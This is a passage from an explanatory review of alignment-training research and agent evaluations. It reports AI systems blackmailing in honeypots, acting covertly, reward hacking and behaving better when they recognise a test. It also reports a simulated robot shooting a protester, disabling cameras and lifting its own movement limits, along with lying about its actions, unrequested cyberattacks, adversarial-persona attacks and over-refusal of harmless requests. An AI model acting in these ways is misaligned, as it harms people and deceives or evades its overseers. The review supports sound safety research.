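3. It drafted the user's message, along with the instructions that would frame the conversation.
4. It reviewed and rewrote this material to make it more realistic, for instance by removing details that a real user would leave out.
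5. It wrote a first response under temporary instructions to follow the constitution.
6. A fresh instance of Claude read the whole exchange beside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the response to match it more closely.

One finished example, which the team picked at random, concerns a power grid. The user is a security architect whose staff must get human approval before any defensive measure that could affect more than 10% of network capacity. The operator introduced this rule after an automated response cut off 47,000 customers. Attackers now move faster than the approvals, so the architect asks how far to raise the threshold.

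The response declines to choose a number, explaining that the decision requires knowledge of the grid and belongs with the company's leaders and perhaps its regulators. It then asks what caused the earlier blackout, suggests automating only small, reversible measures, and looks for ways to speed up the approvals. This helps with the user's actual problem and shows a model treating human control as worth keeping even when it is slow and has drawbacks.

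The team left out steps one at a time to find out which ones mattered. Without step 4, the misalignment rate was 2%, which was within the margin of error of the full pipeline. Without step 6, the rewriting, it was 19%, barely below the model's original 22%, even though the user's dilemmas and the instructions to follow the constitution were still there. The rewriting therefore accounted for nearly all of the benefit. It may have changed the length and tone of the responses as well as their ethical content, so the result does not show which property the model learned from.

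Claude Sonnet 4 did the writing for these experiments and was also the model being trained, so the improvement did not depend on a more capable teacher. Sonnet 4 could already write a better answer when given the relevant principle and a chance to revise, and the training brought its ordinary behaviour closer to that standard.

### Documents and stories as training material

A constitution is long and awkward to teach in full through conversations, so Kutasov and colleagues used synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on machine-written texts that resemble ordinary pretraining material. These texts describe Claude and its constitution in the style of blog posts, academic papers or podcasts. The team trained a base model this way, then used a modest set of chats to turn it into an assistant.

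To get variety, Claude first listed about a hundred types of document and split each into subtypes, such as a French podcast known for its scepticism about AI. It then drafted several documents for each subtype. A new instance of Claude rewrote every draft, and another step scored the result for consistency with the constitution. The instructions banned invented facts about the outside world because the model might learn them as true. They allowed documents to criticise the constitution, as real writing would, but any quotation from Claude had to match the conduct Anthropic wanted.

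The team compared training on these documents with training on chats that contained the same information. Models trained on the documents recalled the constitution more accurately and made up less about it. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that models get most of their knowledge from documents in pretraining and learn how to answer from chats. A model trained to recite unfamiliar claims in conversation might learn that an assistant makes things up.

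Training on a collection of more than 300 million tokens reduced the blackmail rate from over 60% to 25%, and training on one with more emphasis on stories reduced it from 65% to 19%. These rates come from base models that received only generic chat training afterwards, so they cannot be compared with Claude Sonnet 4's 22%, which averages three tests of a finished model. The 19% is also unrelated to the identical figure for the incomplete pipeline.

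Many of the stories had nothing to do with AI safety. In one set of about 12,000, an AI character handled difficult everyday conversations, set boundaries and dealt calmly with criticism, while the narration described its thoughts. Adding these stories lowered the rates of blackmail and other honeypot misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The team chose the theme of good "mental health" because models learn about characters largely from writing about people. It doesn't know whether that theme was necessary or whether any stories about kind and ethical AI would have worked.

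These results are more interesting than a simple fall in blackmail because the training documents differ from the tests. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), an earlier study of the idea, used documents about an AI that acted well or badly in scenarios similar to the study's evaluation questions. Anthropic's documents don't describe the test situation, so the model had to apply general descriptions of character to it.

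A model can learn a text without adopting its values. Models that remembered the constitution better also tended to answer open questions in line with it and to blackmail less, which suggests that they had done more than memorise it. But the answers differed when the team asked "what does Claude think" and "what do you think". Even Claude Opus 4.5 showed this gap, so it had not fully identified itself with the character described.

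### Reinforcement learning and unused tools

Document training comes early, so its effect has to last through later training. Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a Haiku-class model, one with only generic training and three also trained on the constitution documents. They then trained all four with reinforcement learning on tasks that rewarded harmless behaviour. The versions that were better aligned at the start remained so throughout, both in avoiding misconduct and in behaving admirably.

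This was a favourable test because the later training pushed in the same direction as the documents. It shows that the two methods can add to each other's effects, but provides little evidence of what would happen if later tasks rewarded different behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to reward hack in environments that encourage it. Developers would still have to make sure that the rewards agree with the constitution.

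Another experiment changed the reinforcement learning tasks. Most of the original safety tasks consisted of a harmful request with few or no other instructions. The team kept the requests but added descriptions of tools and longer, more varied instructions, some describing a situation where helping might seem acceptable. The tools were never useful, and a person was always present in the conversation. Even so, scores on the honeypots improved faster when training included these tasks.

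The post's opening calls the reduction in misalignment substantial, while its detailed account calls the improvement in the rate of learning small but significant. The more modest description is safer. The team added tools and changed the instructions together, so it's unclear from the experiment how much the tools contributed. The result is still useful in practice because a developer can vary existing safety tasks in this way far more easily than it can build realistic workplaces for agents.

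Anthropic has used its improved methods on every released model from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards. Most of the experiments used Sonnet- and Haiku-class models, and the team has no systematic evidence of how the effects change with model size. A score of zero on the honeypots also doesn't rule out other misconduct, such as Claude Opus 4.6's unauthorised interference in the audit by Lynch and colleagues.

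### Model Spec Midtraining

In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Li, Wichers, Kutasov and colleagues studied how documents about a model spec affect what a model learns from later examples. A model spec describes how a developer wants its model to behave, much like a constitution. Between pretraining and fine-tuning, the researchers trained the model on machine-written memos, research reports, blog posts and other texts that discuss the spec from different angles, according to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*. They then fine-tuned it on examples of the desired behaviour.

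The documents are meant to influence how the model generalises from those examples. In a toy experiment, the later examples expressed a preference for cream cheese. One set of documents connected this preference with affordability, and another connected it with being pro-American. The examples were identical, so if one model then favoured affordable things and the other favoured American things, the documents had caused the difference.

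The more serious test used agentic misalignment scenarios and two open Qwen models, each with about 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) repeated the evaluation on the versions that Li's team had released, and reported the results in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*.

| Training | Qwen2.5, published rate | Qwen2.5, outside measurement | Qwen3, published rate | Qwen3, outside measurement |
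|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instruction training | 68% | 67% | 54% | 51% |
| Examples with written reasoning | 48% | 48% | 14% | 14% |
| Documents, then the same examples | 5% | 3% | 7% | 11% |

Baines and colleagues also rebuilt the training, since the original team had not released all of its code and data. Their version of Qwen2.5 had a misconduct rate of 6% with documents and 44% without them, close to the published result. The benefit depended heavily on the model. Documents removed most of the remaining misconduct in Qwen2.5, but on the outside measurement they lowered Qwen3's rate by only about three percentage points, because the examples had already removed most of its misconduct.

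The toy experiment held up less well. Documents about American values might make a model more pro-American by themselves, whatever it later learns about cheese. To check that documents change the lesson of the examples, researchers need the extra effect of combining the two. If T is the strength of a value after training, this extra effect is

T(both) − T(examples only) − T(documents only) + T(neither)

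If documents alone raised the value by 10 points and examples alone raised it by 5, a rise of 15 points with both would mean an extra effect of zero. Baines and colleagues calculated this extra effect for both values in six models. It was clearly positive in six of the twelve cases, marginally positive in one, and indistinguishable from zero in five. The model with the largest effect for affordability showed none for America. Documents can therefore influence how a model generalises, but researchers cannot yet rely on this.

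### Deliberative alignment against covert actions

Deliberative alignment, an older method that OpenAI introduced in 2024, teaches a model to consult written principles as it reasons. The model first answers prompts that include a safety specification. Developers select answers whose reasoning applies the specification well, remove the specification from the prompts, and fine-tune the model on the resulting prompts and answers. They then train the model with reinforcement learning, using rewards from a judge that is given the specification.

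In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI applied this method to agents. They trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to avoid covert action, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately underperforming in a test. Under the specification, the models had to share their reasoning and intentions, and could not act covertly or strategically deceive people. Across 26 evaluations, with more than 180 environments that differed from the training data, the rate of covert action fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

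The reduction in covert action is impressive because the tests covered far more situations than the blackmail scenario. But the models often wrote that they were probably being tested, and the researchers found causal evidence that this awareness made covert action rarer. They therefore could not rule out that awareness explained part of the improvement.

Simple arithmetic shows how. Let a be the share of runs in which the model recognises a test, and let h and k be its rates of covert action with and without that recognition. The measured rate is

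ah + (1 − a)k

A hypothetical model might act covertly in 1% of the tests it recognises and 20% of the tests it doesn't recognise. If training raises the share of tests it recognises from 40% to 90%, the measured rate of covert action falls from 12.4% to 2.9%, even though the model would behave the same as before whenever it believed a situation was real.

The same equation limits how far a very low measured rate can understate the rate in tests the model doesn't recognise. If o3, with a measured rate of 0.4%, had failed to recognise half of its tests, its rate in those runs could be at most 0.8%. If it had failed to recognise only 5% of them, the rate could be as high as 8%. Evaluators would need to know the share of tests the model failed to recognise, and Heidari and colleagues found that what a model writes is a poor guide to it.

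Anthropic's results could have a similar weakness, because a model trained on thousands of imitation honeypots has had many chances to learn what a honeypot looks like. This objection applies less to the advice data and the stories, which contain few cues that resemble a honeypot. That is another reason to prefer them to imitation honeypots as training data.

### Tests by other researchers

Outsiders cannot retrain Claude because Anthropic does not release its weights, so they have tried the methods on open models. *Constitutional adapters* (Lowet and Kurzeja, 2026) came closest to repeating the advice-and-stories method. Lowet was in Anthropic's fellowship programme, so the study is only partly independent. The researchers had Claude Opus 5 write about 18,000 pieces of advice and stories based on Claude's constitution, then used them to train small add-ons, which change a model's behaviour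 while its original weights stay fixed.

Their experiment had a control that Anthropic's comparisons lacked, a second collection made in almost the same way but based on a handbook about careful work, with no ethical content. Subtracting the handbook's effect from the constitution's left a change that came more specifically from the constitution. In tests where an agent with email could leak embarrassing information to reach its goal or avoid shutdown, add-ons based on the constitution almost eliminated the leaks and did better than a summary of the constitution in the model's instructions.

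The handbook alone made models easier to manipulate into giving harmful answers, so well-written text by Claude was not enough to produce the benefit. But at the standard strength, the ethical training add-ons raised refusals of harmless requests by 10 to 18 percentage points and made the main model somewhat worse at programming and using tools. That model had only about 4 billion parameters, and the effects in three other model families were generally smaller and less consistent.

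The public version of the blackmail test has become nearly useless for such comparisons. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) ran the blackmail scenario and a corporate espionage scenario on four recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and found no harmful actions in 48 runs. The researchers attribute this to developers training on the scenarios, which have long been public. That is plausible, although 48 clean runs would still be compatible with an average rate of about 6%. The researchers had hoped to test a new way of prompting models to reason ethically, but there were no harmful actions for it to reduce. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) had the same problem when it applied constitution-based training to OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, which did not blackmail anyone even before the training.

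Baines and colleagues invented a world for their experiment instead of using public tests. In it, a model assigned trading crews to voyages, either by following a charter that ignored cost or by choosing the cheapest crew. They first trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter. They then trained it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Since the examples fit both rules, this preference came from the documents.

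Then the team replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the cheapest crew. Adherence to the charter fell to 13%. The two versions remained about equally likely to describe and endorse the charter in conversation, so an interview about values would have revealed almost none of the change in behaviour.

The documents were also a weak substitute for demonstrations. When the demonstrations covered only five of the charter's seven clauses, documents about the whole charter raised adherence to the other two from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% in a smaller model. The gain was smaller when the documents described those two clauses but included no worked cases. This matters because developers hope a constitution will guide agents in situations nobody has thought to demonstrate.

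A shipping charter is very different from ordinary morality, and Baines and colleagues trained most versions only once. They also expect that leading developers have better methods than the public ones they used. In their reproduction of the agentic misalignment test, document training held up somewhat better. With 2% of the examples rewritten to oppose the spec, Qwen2.5's misalignment rate rose from 6% to 31%, compared with 65% for a version trained on the same examples without the documents. With 20% rewritten, even the version trained on documents returned to 67%, its rate before any of this training.

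Other developers and researchers have had mixed results. OpenAI ran its own experiments for *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026). According to Baines and colleagues, the effects tended to disappear during later training in reasoning, and there was no clear improvement on more realistic tests of chat and agents. Jose and Stastny (2026) report in *Shallow Beliefs* that a study by Khursheed and colleagues found no benefit from adding documents to constitution-based chat training.

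Jose and Stastny found a similar gap between what a model says and how it develops. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 200 million tokens of documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good conduct, hoping to prevent the model from becoming broadly misaligned if it later learned to reward hack. The model defended this view when questioned and in debates, but after learning to reward hack, it was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Documents that linked reward hacking to unrelated ethical opinions did have the intended effect. Jose and Stastny infer that document training is better at creating new associations than at replacing old ones. However, Anthropic's stories reduced blackmail even though they were meant to replace an old association, the expectation that a threatened AI turns on people. The two studies used different models, documents and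 later training, so it is unclear which of these explains the different results.

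## Reinforcement learning with moral rewards

Developers can also use reinforcement learning with an explicit moral rule, written as a formula, that sets the reward for each of the model's choices. Nobody has to write an ideal response, and anyone can read and dispute the formula. More commonly, the rewards come from people's preferences between responses, so the values remain implicit in a large set of comparisons.

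Most of this research uses simple games in which the agent must give something up to act well. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) tested leading models in such games and found that they often failed to act morally when doing so was against their own interests, even when the instructions made the moral context explicit.

### Rewarding a rule or the common good

*Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) used the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. In any single round, defecting earns a player one point more whatever the other does, but two defectors do worse than two cooperators.

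Let P be the agent's points in a round and Q the opponent's. The team compared four rewards:

- **Selfish:** P.
- **Rule-based (deontological):** −3 if the agent defects after the opponent cooperated in the previous round, and 0 otherwise.
- **Welfare-based (utilitarian):** P + Q.
- **Combined:** P − 3 if the agent breaks that rule, and P otherwise.

Any output other than the two permitted moves earned −6. The table works through one round in which the opponent cooperated the time before.

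| Agent's move | Opponent's move | Points (agent, opponent) | Selfish | Rule-based | Welfare-based | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3, 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 4, 0 | 4 | −3 | 4 | 1 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0, 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Defect | Defect | 1, 1 | 1 | −3 | 2 | −2 |

The selfish reward favours defecting by one point whatever the opponent does this round, while the other three favour cooperating by two or three. If the opponent had defected in the previous round, the rule-based reward would be 0 for either move, and the combined reward would favour defecting. The welfare-based reward would still favour cooperating, because in this game cooperation always adds two points to the joint total.

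Tennant and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B, a small open model with about 2 billion parameters, mainly against an opponent that copied the model's previous move. They labeled the moves "action1" and "action2" and instructed the model to get the highest score, without mentioning cooperation. With the selfish reward, the model learned to defect, although steady cooperation with this opponent would have earned 3 points a round instead of 1. With the rule-based reward, it almost never defected against a cooperator, and it cooperated more than the rule required. The welfare-based reward produced mutual cooperation. With the combined reward, the model cooperated about half the time but still followed the rule. Moral training also largely reversed a selfish strategy the model had learned first.

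The team then tried the models on four other games, with new names for the moves. They measured moral regret, which is the highest moral reward an agent could have earned minus the reward it earned. The model trained on the rule had very little moral regret in any game. It mostly defected after the opponent defected, but almost never after the opponent cooperated.

The welfare-trained model nearly always cooperated, even in a game where the players' joint total depended on defecting. It had apparently learned to cooperate, which maximised welfare in the training game, rather than to maximise welfare in general. Its behaviour during training would have looked the same either way. Tennant and colleagues suggest that the training game biased it towards cooperation, or that it could not take the opponent's previous move into account.

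Some of the learning was also tied to particular words. When the team kept the old names but swapped their meanings, the models could not adjust. They did carry their strategies over to new names, so they had learned more than a preference for one word. But every test game used the same layout, with a small table of points, so the results are weak evidence about less structured situations.

The two moral rewards also require different information. To compute the welfare-based reward, the developer must know or estimate what everyone gains and loses, whereas the rule requires only a record of the opponent's last move. Similarly, for an office agent, checking whether an email disclosed a confidential file would be easier than adding up the email's effects on everyone concerned.

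A moral formula can also supply examples for a model to imitate. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) calculated the best moves for a selfish player and for a morally motivated one, then used these moves for supervised fine-tuning of GPT-4o, a much larger model than Gemma-2-2B.

### Which games teach something more general

*Pedagogical Games*, a study on the website of the machine learning conference ICML, examined whether such training carries over to situations that don't look like games. A model trained only on numerical games, with no moral language, took up to 35% fewer harmful actions in unrelated interactive environments. The reduction followed training on repeated public goods games, but not on pairwise reciprocity games, a family that includes the prisoner's dilemma.

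In a public goods game, each member of a group decides how much to give to a shared pool. *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026) describes a version in which ten agents start with 10 tokens each, and the game triples the pool and divides it equally. If an agent has W tokens and contributes a share c of them, its payoff is

W(1 − c) + 0.3 × (everyone's contributions)

Each token contributed is worth 3 tokens to the group but only 0.3 to the agent that gave it. If all ten agents contribute everything in the first round, each ends with 30 tokens. If one contributes nothing, it ends with 37 and the others end with 27.

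The improvement in *Pedagogical Games* also required the game's complexity to match the model's capability. This fits the results of Tennant and colleagues, since a two-player game has easy shortcuts, such as always cooperating or copying the other player's last move. In a larger group, an agent has no single partner to repay, so it may have to weigh its own gain against a common interest. This may be why public goods games worked better, though that is a conjecture.

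*Beyond single agent safety*, a 2026 funding request by Yves for research that builds on Tennant and colleagues' work, offers some informal support for the finding about two-player games. Yves says that training on two-player games has not yet transferred to games with many players. This is a progress note on unfinished work, so it deserves little weight.

If the 35% figure is a relative reduction, even this best result leaves about two-thirds of the harmful actions. It is still notable because the training contained no descriptions of harm for the model to recognise later.

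### An artificial conscience and run-time steering

The MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which Pan and colleagues introduced in 2023, covers a much wider range of moral choices. It consists of 134 text-based games with more than 572,000 scenes. Actions are labeled for deception, killing, theft and other harms, so researchers can count an agent's violations as well as its points.

The main agents in these experiments are smaller networks, not general-purpose language models, and each learns one game by trial and error. For every action a in a scene s, such an agent estimates an action value Q(s, a), roughly the points it can expect to earn from there. The agent with an artificial conscience also has a classifier that estimates how harmful each action is. During training, the adjusted value is

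Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − λ if f(s, a) > γ, and Q(s, a) otherwise

Here f is the classifier's harm score, γ is the threshold above which an action counts as harmful, and λ is the penalty. Suppose stealing a key has a value of 5 and bargaining for it has a value of 4.5. A penalty of 1 lowers the value of stealing to 4, so the agent bargains. If stealing had a value of 6, the agent would still steal. The conscience only lowers the value of a harmful action, whereas a permission control can forbid the action however much the agent would gain from it.

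Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, left the trained agent alone and changed its choices at run time. They trained a classifier for each kind of harm and used its output to create a second set of probabilities, which favoured actions without that harm. They then blended the two sets:

π(a) = (1 − α) × P_points(a) + α × P_ethics(a)

If the agent would lie with 90% probability and the ethical probabilities give lying 10%, setting α to 0.5 results in a 50% probability of lying. The table shows averages over ten games, with violations and power-seeking scaled so that a player choosing at random scores 100.

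| Player | Share of available points | Ethical violations | Power-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 12.0% | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points only | 29.7% | 162 | 164 |
| Trained with an artificial conscience | 27.7% | 106 | 106 |
| Steered at run time, α = 0.5 | 15.6% | 100 | 96 |
| Steered at run time, α = 1 | 11.9% | 95 | 88 |

The conscience lowered the agent's score by about 7% and removed most of the extra violations that training for points had produced. Steering at half strength reduced violations slightly further but lowered the score by 47%. At full strength, the agent earned no more points than a random player. Mujtaba and colleagues present steering, their method, as the better aligned of the two. The totals in the table support this, but the conscience reduced violations nearly as much with a far smaller loss of points.

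Steering does better when the aim is to reduce one type of harm. At half strength, it lowered deception from 142 to 79, compared with 98 for the conscience. Developers can also change α without retraining the agent. But suppressing one harm can encourage another, because the games often offer a choice between harms, such as killing someone or deceiving them. The classifiers also missed about one in ten harmful actions on average.

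The same adjustment can also steer agents towards harm. When the team did this to conscience-trained agents, deception, killing and intended harm rose close to the levels of the agent trained only for points. Run-time steering is therefore only as safe as the control over its settings, and containment has the same weakness.

### Moral training under adversarial personas

A moral reward can also score the reasoning that leads to an action. *MoralReason* (2025) used this approach and tested its models on dilemmas they had not seen in training. The score for agreement with rule-based ethics rose by 0.450 to 0.657. Training for utilitarian ethics also worked, but virtue ethics, which focuses on good character, was harder to teach.

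*Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (Singh, 2026) compared rewards for actions with rewards for reasoning and tested whether the benefits survive an adversarial persona, an inserted instruction that tells the model to adopt an identity or outlook opposed to its moral training. Singh placed the persona among the model's main instructions, where it should have the most influence.

The experiment used Gemma-2-27B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, whose names give their approximate size in billions of parameters. Each model had an untrained version and three versions trained on the prisoner's dilemma. One was rewarded only with game points. The other two received game points plus half of a moral score. For one of them, the score came from a rule about actions, and for the other it came from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which graded the model's written reasoning from 0 to 4.

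Singh then gave every version 30 short stories with four possible actions each. Each action had a harm score between 0 and 1, based on ratings for harm, deception, manipulation, selfishness and unfairness. The personas fell into five categories: practical arguments against moral rules, appeals to authority, fictional role-play, direct orders to ignore ethics, and claims that conventional morality is itself harmful. The table shows how much the personas raised the harm score on average, with 95% confidence intervals.

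| Version | Gemma-2-27B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.162 ± 0.065 | 0.180 ± 0.066 | 0.046 ± 0.077 |
| Game points only | 0.153 ± 0.066 | 0.134 ± 0.072 | 0.071 ± 0.065 |
| Moral reward for actions | 0.032 ± 0.040 | 0.046 ± 0.056 | 0.043 ± 0.057 |
| Moral reward for reasoning | 0.031 ± 0.037 | 0.061 ± 0.053 | 0.027 ± 0.054 |

For Gemma-2-27B, the intervals of the two morally trained versions lie entirely below those of the other two, which is good evidence that moral training helped. For Gemma-2-9B, the morally trained versions' intervals overlap with that of the version trained on game points, so the table doesn't establish that the moral part of the reward helped. For Llama, all four intervals overlap, so this doesn't establish that moral training protected it. The results also don't establish that rewarding reasoning works better than rewarding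 actions in any of the three models.

Overlapping intervals also do not prove that two versions are equally vulnerable. Singh calculated the intervals as if the versions had faced different stories, but all of them faced the same 30, so a story-by-story comparison might detect smaller effects. For example, on the study's 200 yes-or-no questions about ethics, asked without any persona, the untrained Gemma-2-27B answered 156 correctly and each morally trained version answered 133. The 95% intervals for these scores overlap by about one percentage point, yet a standard test of the difference gives a p-value of about 0.01, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large.

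The training also lowered the larger model's accuracy in judging ethical questions from 78% to 66.5%, even though the model made better choices in the stories. The two smaller models showed no such drop.

A larger experiment used only Gemma-2-27B, with 205 stories and five training runs per method. This time, personas also appeared in a quarter of the training episodes. The personas raised the untrained model's harm score by 0.175 on average, compared with 0.045 after training with a reward for actions and 0.030 after training with a reward for reasoning. The increase was still 0.168 for a version that saw personas in training but received random rewards, so exposure to personas doesn't explain the improvement.

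It is less clear what caused the change in the model. Gemma-2-27B cooperated in more than 95% of rounds before any training, so the moral reward for actions applied to only 10 of 3,040 training outputs. Singh suggests that these rare rewards pushed the model in a moral direction, but concedes that some other property of a rare reward could be responsible. The random reward was frequent, so comparing the two cannot rule out the second explanation. Claude graded the model's reasoning, and the reward based on those grades may have taught the model Claude's general preferences as well as moral content. No version was rewarded for good reasoning about a non-moral subject, which would have been a control similar to Lowet and Kurzeja's handbook, and nobody checked Claude's grades against human judgements.

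Fictional role-play still raised the harm score of the reasoning-trained model from 0.045 to 0.167, compared with a rise from 0.060 to 0.280 in the untrained model. A written safety instruction placed before the persona helped little. It reduced the harm score under role-play by only 1% to 14% in Gemma-2-27B and often increased it in the smaller models.

### How far the results apply to frontier agents

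The sizes of these effects are unlikely to carry over to general-purpose agents. Singh's largest model is small by 2026 standards, and its test had it choose from four ready-made actions, which is closer to answering the questionnaires that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young criticise than to using email or a command line. The agents in the MACHIAVELLI experiments learned each game separately, so their results are limited evidence about a general-purpose model that moves between unfamiliar tasks.

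The difference between a habit and a principle may matter at any scale. If two principles recommend the same action throughout training, the reward cannot determine which one the model learns. Baines and colleagues had the same problem with examples that were consistent with both following the charter and choosing the lowest price. Developers can reduce the problem by including situations where the principles recommend different actions, such as games in which cooperation sometimes lowers the joint total.

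A model that already cooperates almost every time has little to learn from a simple prisoner's dilemma, so a frontier model would probably need much harder environments. Those environments seldom have a table of points, so a developer would have to rely on a judge to score the agent's conduct, as OpenAI did in deliberative alignment. A judge is less transparent than an explicit formula and creates opportunities for reward hacking.

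## Behaviour in new and high-stakes situations

Developers can train an agent on only a small sample of the situations it will meet, so its behaviour in the rest matters a great deal. A situation can be out-of-distribution, or unlike those in training, in several ways. Its form may be new, as when a model that learned restraint in chat gets tools or a robot body. Its domain may be new, such as battlefield images instead of office email. The stakes may be higher, so that a mistake could cause a death rather than an embarrassing leak. The agent may have more autonomy and work for days without anyone checking each step. Two of its values may also conflict in a way that no training example resolved, as when obeying the person in charge would mean failing to protect a stranger.

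Good behaviour under one of these changes is weak evidence of good behaviour under the others. Kutasov and colleagues trained on advice to users facing dilemmas, and the benefits carried over to dilemmas that the agent faced itself, but the tests were still fictional written scenarios set in offices.

### Robots and longer tasks

*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models on six everyday scenarios, both as written hypotheticals and as simulations in which the model controlled a robot. The models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless in the written versions, but did much worse in the simulations. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office in 62 of 100, although it knew or suspected that it had.

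These failures have different causes. The researchers found that the models often failed to understand their surroundings, and a model that doesn't recognise a knife or a toddler can't act on its values about keeping the child safe. Better ethical training would do little to fix that. The denials are harder to excuse, because the model at least suspected the truth and still gave a false account. The team designed the scenarios to bring out failures, so the rates aren't estimates of how often a household robot would fail in these ways. But they show that a model can be less safe as a robot than its good answers in text suggest.

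Longer, less supervised work can bring out behaviour that a short test would miss. SAN's *Researchers put chatbots in a simulation* describes five simulated worlds that the start-up Emergence AI ran for up to 16 days, with ten agents in each. The agents had to solve problems to obtain energy and survive. In the world run by Claude models, all ten agents survived and the researchers recorded no crimes, while in the Gemini world they recorded 683 crimes over 15 days. Crime in the Gemini world started with minor violations and grew after the agents stopped trusting one another, so a test that ended on the first day would have made Gemini look much safer.

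The agents running on GPT-5 Mini were also peaceful, but they failed to earn energy and all died within a week. Their harmlessness resembles that of a model that refuses dangerous requests because it rarely uses its tools. The comparison is also small. The ten agents in each world influenced one another, so each model family effectively had one run rather than ten.

### The armed delivery robot

*We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, published November 30, 2026) tested AI models in a conflict that their task did not mention, with lives at stake. Each model controlled a simulated delivery robot whose tools included a gun, and received an image from the robot's camera at every step. Its only job was to deliver a package. Each of the five models went through each of three scenes 30 times, for a total of 450 runs.

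The Romanian news article *Cinci modele de inteligență artificială au primit un robot, un colet* (2026) describes how five AI models behaved while making a delivery. In one scene, a protester blocked the entrance to the warehouse. GPT-5.6 shot him in 21 of 30 runs and carried on with the delivery. In another, a man was hitting a warehouse worker with a bat. GPT-5.6 shot the attacker in 13 of 30 runs and Gemini 4 Neon shot him in 20. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and Astra 6.2 never shot anyone. When the man attacked the worker, Fable tried to restrain him, Astra called for help and continued its delivery, and Opus abandoned the delivery and tried to contact the emergency services.

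The two shootings raise different moral questions. The protester was in the way but endangered nobody, so shooting him resembles blackmailing an executive to finish an assignment. When the researchers later asked GPT-5.6 to justify this, it called the shooting a needless escalation and said it should have kept to non-lethal options, so it could state the right principle even though it had not acted on it. Shooting the attacker might have protected the worker, and many people would accept lethal force there as a last resort. Gemini called shooting him the only morally justifiable action, but it had not tried all its other options.

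In the third scene, someone was painting graffiti on the warehouse, and no model used violence. But in three runs GPT-5.6 entered a staff-only room, disabled the security cameras and removed restrictions on its own movement, none of which helped deliver the package. A test that counted only shootings would have recorded those runs as harmless.

The researchers also tried telling the models that they were in a simulation. GPT-5.6 shot the worker's attacker in 7 of 10 runs without this notice and in 1 of 10 with it. If the notice had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 2% of the time. But GPT-5.6 had fired in only 13 of 30 runs of this scene in the main experiment, and 1 in 10 is less clearly below that rate. If the model had fired because it thought nobody real could be hurt, it should have fired more often after the notice. It fired less often, perhaps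 because the word "simulation" suggested a test.

That possibility also affects the clean results. The blogger cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites Anthropic's finding that awareness of a test shaped a choice by Opus 5.5 in 36% of its audit transcripts. Opus may have recognised the warehouse as a test too. Even 30 clean runs of a scene are compatible with a true misbehaviour rate of up to about 10% in that scene.

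The scenario is contrived, since few firms would arm a delivery robot, and including a gun among the tools may suggest to a model that it should use it. Leaving out the gun would also have prevented every shooting, whatever the models' values. But the test shows that some leading models will choose lethal force when nobody has asked for it and milder options are available.

The UK AI Security Institute found in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra carried out cyberattacks nobody had requested in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web. The order was the opposite in the robot test, where GPT-5.6 fired often and Astra 6.2 never did. The versions are not identical, but the contrast is a reason not to assume that a model that shows restraint in one domain will show it in another.

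### Why a good result does not identify its cause

Two of the three models that never fired were Claude models, but the robot test can't establish whether Anthropic's training on ethical reasoning and its constitution was the reason. A released model is the combined result of its pretraining data, its size, its ability to interpret images, several kinds of fine-tuning and a great deal of reinforcement learning, most of it on tasks unrelated to ethics. Opus 5.5 might have held its fire because of the ethical training, because it had learned to refuse anything involving weapons, because it understood the scene better than GPT-5.6 did, or because it suspected a test.

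To isolate one training step, researchers need two versions of a model that differ only in that step:

effect of the step = harm rate without it − harm rate with it

A test of a released model measures only the second rate. Measuring the first requires an unreleased version that the developer would have to train specially. Comparing two released models doesn't solve the problem, because they differ in many training steps at once. Astra 6.2 was as restrained as the Claude models without being trained as Claude, so more than one training method can evidently lead to restraint in this test. Models from the same developer can also differ greatly, as Astra 6.2 and GPT-5.6 do.

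Kutasov and colleagues made controlled comparisons, so their experiments are better evidence about ethical training than any released model's score. The experiments do not establish whether the same training would keep a larger model from firing a robot's gun.

### Marking military targets on request

The same difficulty arises when a released model behaves badly, as in a test of military targeting that the evaluation company Vals AI published in November 2026. Geby Jaff and Anthony Ozerov tested 14 models from eight companies. They showed the models computer-generated drone images of battlefields and asked them to mark military targets. In a second test, a model had to report whether it could see people in an image. If it reported people, it then received an image of the same place after an air strike.

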